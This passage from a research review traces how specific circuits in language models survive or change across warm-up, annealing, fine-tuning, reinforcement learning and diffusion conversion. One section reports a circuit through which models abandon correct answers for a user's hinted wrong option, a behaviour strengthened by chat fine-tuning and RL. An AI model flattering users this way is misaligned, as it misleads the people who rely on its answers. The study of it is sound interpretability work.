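| Parts | Only these parts copied | Only these parts randomised |
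|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and those six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The first layer's MLP block writes a nearly constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads use this vector as a fixed reference, which lets them attend by distance alone. When the researchers set the block's output to zero, the main previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, the head worked normally. The textbook description of the circuit as two heads omits this MLP block.

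The copied weights might still have contained hidden knowledge of English. Fittschen and colleagues therefore wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random model, using a few statistics from the warmed-up model but none of its weights. The handwritten circuit gave 102% of the full benefit. This is about as direct as evidence of a circuit's effect can be, though it comes from one architecture and one point in training.

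The circuit also stayed in place. The researchers ran the second stage three times from one warmed-up model, each time with new embeddings, a new tokenizer and a new data order. The three resulting models' sets of induction heads overlapped by an average of 0.83 after the English warm-up and 0.87 after the parts-of-speech warm-up. Without a warm-up, three runs from the same random starting weights had no induction heads in common.

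The benefit faded anyway, because the comparison model formed its own induction heads after roughly 15 to 30 million words, or 21 to 42 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts 39 million tokens for these batches. After 300 million words, the English warm-up's advantage was under 1%, within the variation between seeds, while the best Shuffle-Dyck warm-up was still 3% ahead. A circuit can therefore survive a change of stage without making a lasting difference to performance. For unknown reasons, warm-ups of only one million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 and 30 million words of the second stage.

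A warm-up on logic seems to have more lasting effects. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, reset the embeddings and output layer, and continued with 100 billion tokens of educational web text. By the end, perplexity was only 1% lower than without the warm-up, but average accuracy on 17 language tasks was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% without it. The choice of tasks may exaggerate the benefit, since Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one warmed-up model reached 80%. Even so, Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, which could miss a difference like this. The logic model's middle layers also still represented text differently at the end, which shows a lasting internal change but doesn't identify a circuit.

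Warm-up does not help in every case. Fittschen and colleagues cite one 2026 replication in which the gain from formal languages varied with model size, tokenizer and language, and another study in which it depended on how the comparison model's random weights were chosen.

### Annealing and the IOI circuit

Li and Subramani searched for circuits at eight checkpoints from the main pretraining of OLMo 2 1B and in two annealed versions of it. Each anneal used about 51 billion tokens of selected text. At every checkpoint they ablated the IOI circuit, then a matched random set of components as a control. Their measure of necessity differs from the one Yao and colleagues used for verb agreement:

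necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy with nothing ablated

The necessity of the IOI circuit was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of main pretraining, then fell to between 9% and 13% after annealing. These figures are for a generously defined circuit, which includes every component that ranked in the top 30% on at least 95% of the prompts.

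It is tempting to conclude that annealing replaced the circuit, but the score can fall for other reasons. One is that random ablation may have become more harmful, as in this invented example:

| Accuracy | Before annealing | After annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 100% | 100% |
| Random components ablated | 80% | 30% |
| Circuit ablated | 20% | 20% |
| **Necessity** | **60%** | **10%** |

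Ablating the circuit does the same damage in both columns. Some of that damage could come from removing many components, regardless of which ones, because OLMo 2 1B has only 272 and performs poorly when many are removed. On multiple-choice questions about colours, ablating the circuit in the annealed models cut accuracy from at least 93% to 28–30%, and ablating random components cut it to 38–63%.

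The circuit may also have shrunk. Li and Subramani searched for the circuit again at every checkpoint and kept only the components that nearly all prompts shared. In a narrower version of the IOI circuit, these made up 19–26% of each prompt's components during most of main pretraining but only 7% after annealing. If the broader version shrank too, the later ablation removed less of the model. Alternatively, annealing may have spread the task over more heads, so that the remaining heads could compensate for the ablated ones.

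To choose between these explanations, researchers could take the circuit found at the end of main pretraining and ablate it in the annealed model, using several random ablations as controls. If the ablation did as much damage as it did before annealing, that would indicate that annealing had kept the circuit. If it did much less, cross-model patching could show which heads had taken over. Because annealing both changes the training text and lowers the learning rate, researchers would also need separate runs that make only one of these changes.

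Accuracy rose sharply on other tasks, from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on easy science questions and from 38% to 98% on the colour questions. Li and Subramani think the selected text probably contained material like these tasks. Because accuracy on the science questions was near chance before annealing, a low necessity score at that point can't show that the circuit was missing. The model may have learned to find the answers during annealing, or it may have already been able to find them and learned only to respond with a letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that their 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model could similarly find answers but not give the matching letter.

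### Fine-tuning

Early studies found that fine-tuning mostly left old circuits in place. Prakash and colleagues gave Llama 7B a list of objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one of the boxes contained. They found a circuit of 72 heads that works out the position of the right object in the list, passes this position to the end of the prompt and uses it there to fetch the object. They then ran the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with all other heads ablated.

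| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on conversations preserved the circuit. Fine-tuning on arithmetic strengthened it, since its original 72 heads alone did better than the whole original model. A new search in each arithmetic model found a larger circuit of about 175 heads, including most of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues then used cross-model patching to locate the improvement. They copied the output of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama 7B, and Llama's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level.

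Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied abilities that fine-tuning seemed to remove. They trained small transformers to count how often a letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a". The models could take a shortcut by counting "a" and adding one, and they seemed to lose the ability to report the number of "a"s. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability. The researchers call such a thin layer over an old ability a wrapper, which corresponds to what this report calls a bypass.

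In a similar test, they trained a model to write stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned it to avoid twists, then trained it to write them again. After the most thorough removal, 12% of its stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 updates of retraining, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the other's. After 300 updates, the shares were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on only 16 stories. The loss is better evidence, because the retrained model's loss fell within 300 updates to a level that the comparison models never reached.

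Both studies looked at abilities the original model already had. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose arithmetic tasks that Pythia 1.4B did badly before fine-tuning. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections changed two to three times as much as the components did, mainly in the middle layers. This suggests that a model learning a new task rewires parts it already has. Some of the difference may be noise in the circuit search, though they tested how stable the circuits were when the prompts changed. The circuit found before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because it reproduces the behavior of a model that mostly gets the answers wrong.

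### Reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct to answer science questions with each method and searched for the circuit before and after training. The circuit kept 52% of its original heads after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after reinforcement learning.

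These circuits cover about half of all the heads in the model, so they would overlap a good deal by chance. A random selection the size of the fine-tuned model's circuit would contain 46% of the original heads, and one the size of the RL model's would contain 51%. Fine-tuning therefore preserved only 6 percentage points more than chance, and RL 17 points more. The difference still favours RL, but it comes from one model and one task, and the searches were not repeated. The paper describes the RL model as starting from the fine-tuned one. If so, either RL brought back some of the original heads, rather than protecting them from change, or the search was noisy.

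The most detailed study of a circuit across these stages is Gupta, Zhang and Jin's *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026). They gave models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, then added a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". The models often switched to the hinted option. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting eight attention heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, across four kinds of hint. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

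In plain text, which both pretrained and chat models can read, later training significantly reduced switching away from right answers in four of the six model families and increased it in one. In chat format, chat models switch more often than their pretrained versions, which seems to support the common view that training with human preferences causes switching. But four of the six pretrained models scored near chance in that format, so they had few right answers to abandon.

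The heads existed before fine-tuning, and a little ordinary fine-tuning was enough for the model to use them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. The resulting model switched answers in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads identified in Meta's own chat version of Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the new switches. Putting eight ordinary chat turns before the question also made the pretrained model switch far more often, without any fine-tuning.

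Reinforcement learning (RL) then strengthened the effect. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a hint raised the probability of the wrong option more after RL than after DPO, the stage just before it. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues took two pairs of models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 7 billion, and ran each model with its partner's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to its partner's behaviour. Some random sets of layers did as well, but they included a layer that holds one of the circuit's main heads. When that layer was excluded, all 20 random sets in each pair moved behaviour by less than 30%. The circuit plays only a modest role when models write free-form answers.

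*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) finds stronger and more varied activity inside models after RL. This is consistent with RL strengthening circuits, but the paper does not track any individual circuit.

RL can also produce abilities that the earlier model hardly had. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied this in a controlled setting, where traces of the model's solutions showed it getting better at single steps and then combining several into one. They also used RL to train Qwen3 4B to simplify logical circuits. After training, it found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. These solutions combined existing abilities in new ways. Nobody has yet searched for the circuits behind them, so the new combinations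 could come from new connections between existing heads, as in the arithmetic study, or from something else.

### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

After all these stages, the model still writes one token after another. A masked diffusion model instead starts from a text with gaps and fills them in over several passes, using the words on both sides. Developers can convert a next-token model into a masked diffusion model by training it further. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two models before and after conversion: Qwen2.5 7B, which became Dream, and Llama 2 7B, which became DiffuLLaMA.

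They used EAP-IG to find the 1,000 most important connections for each task. The table shows how many of these connections each pair shares, calculated from the published overlaps, and the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 320 | 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
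| Greater-than | 450 | 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 370 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 16 | 60 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves circuits for tasks that can be solved from the preceding text, such as IOI, and reorganises those for tasks that depend on the whole text. The depths of the important components support this, since they moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs on the last two tasks but only slightly later on IOI. The connections support it less well, because most of the top 1,000 connections changed even for IOI, and the Qwen pair shared more of them when filling in phrases than on IOI.

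The comparison covers only prompts that both models got right, which were about a fifth of the Countdown prompts. Kong and colleagues point out that conversion changes the training text and the optimization as well as the objective. To isolate the effect of the objective, they would need a third model that continued next-token training on the same new text.

### What carries over to a deployed model

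If a pretrained model already does a task well, the circuit found in it is a good guide to where to look in a chat model built from the same weights. The box-tracking heads and the heads that follow hints both stayed in use after fine-tuning. The IOI circuit, one of the most studied, may be an exception in OLMo 2 1B.

The pretrained model is much less useful for predicting how strongly the chat model will use the circuit. Meta's chat model and AI2's Tulu 3 both started from Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between them come from the later stages of training. Gupta and colleagues found that a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's model than in Tulu 3.

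Failure at a task before fine-tuning does not reliably predict failure afterwards. The pretrained model may have the necessary parts but not recognise the format, as with the hints, or later training may combine weak abilities into a reliable one, as with logical circuits. An ability that seems to have been removed may only have been bypassed, and can then return after a few updates.

The inference is weaker still when the small model comes from a different family than the deployed model. Its head numbers don't identify the corresponding heads in the deployed model, and if it is a Pythia model, it has never been annealed on selected text. It provides a proposed algorithm, which researchers then have to test in the deployed model with ablations, random controls and prompts in both plain text and chat format. These tests require the weights, so only the developer can run them on most commercial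 models.
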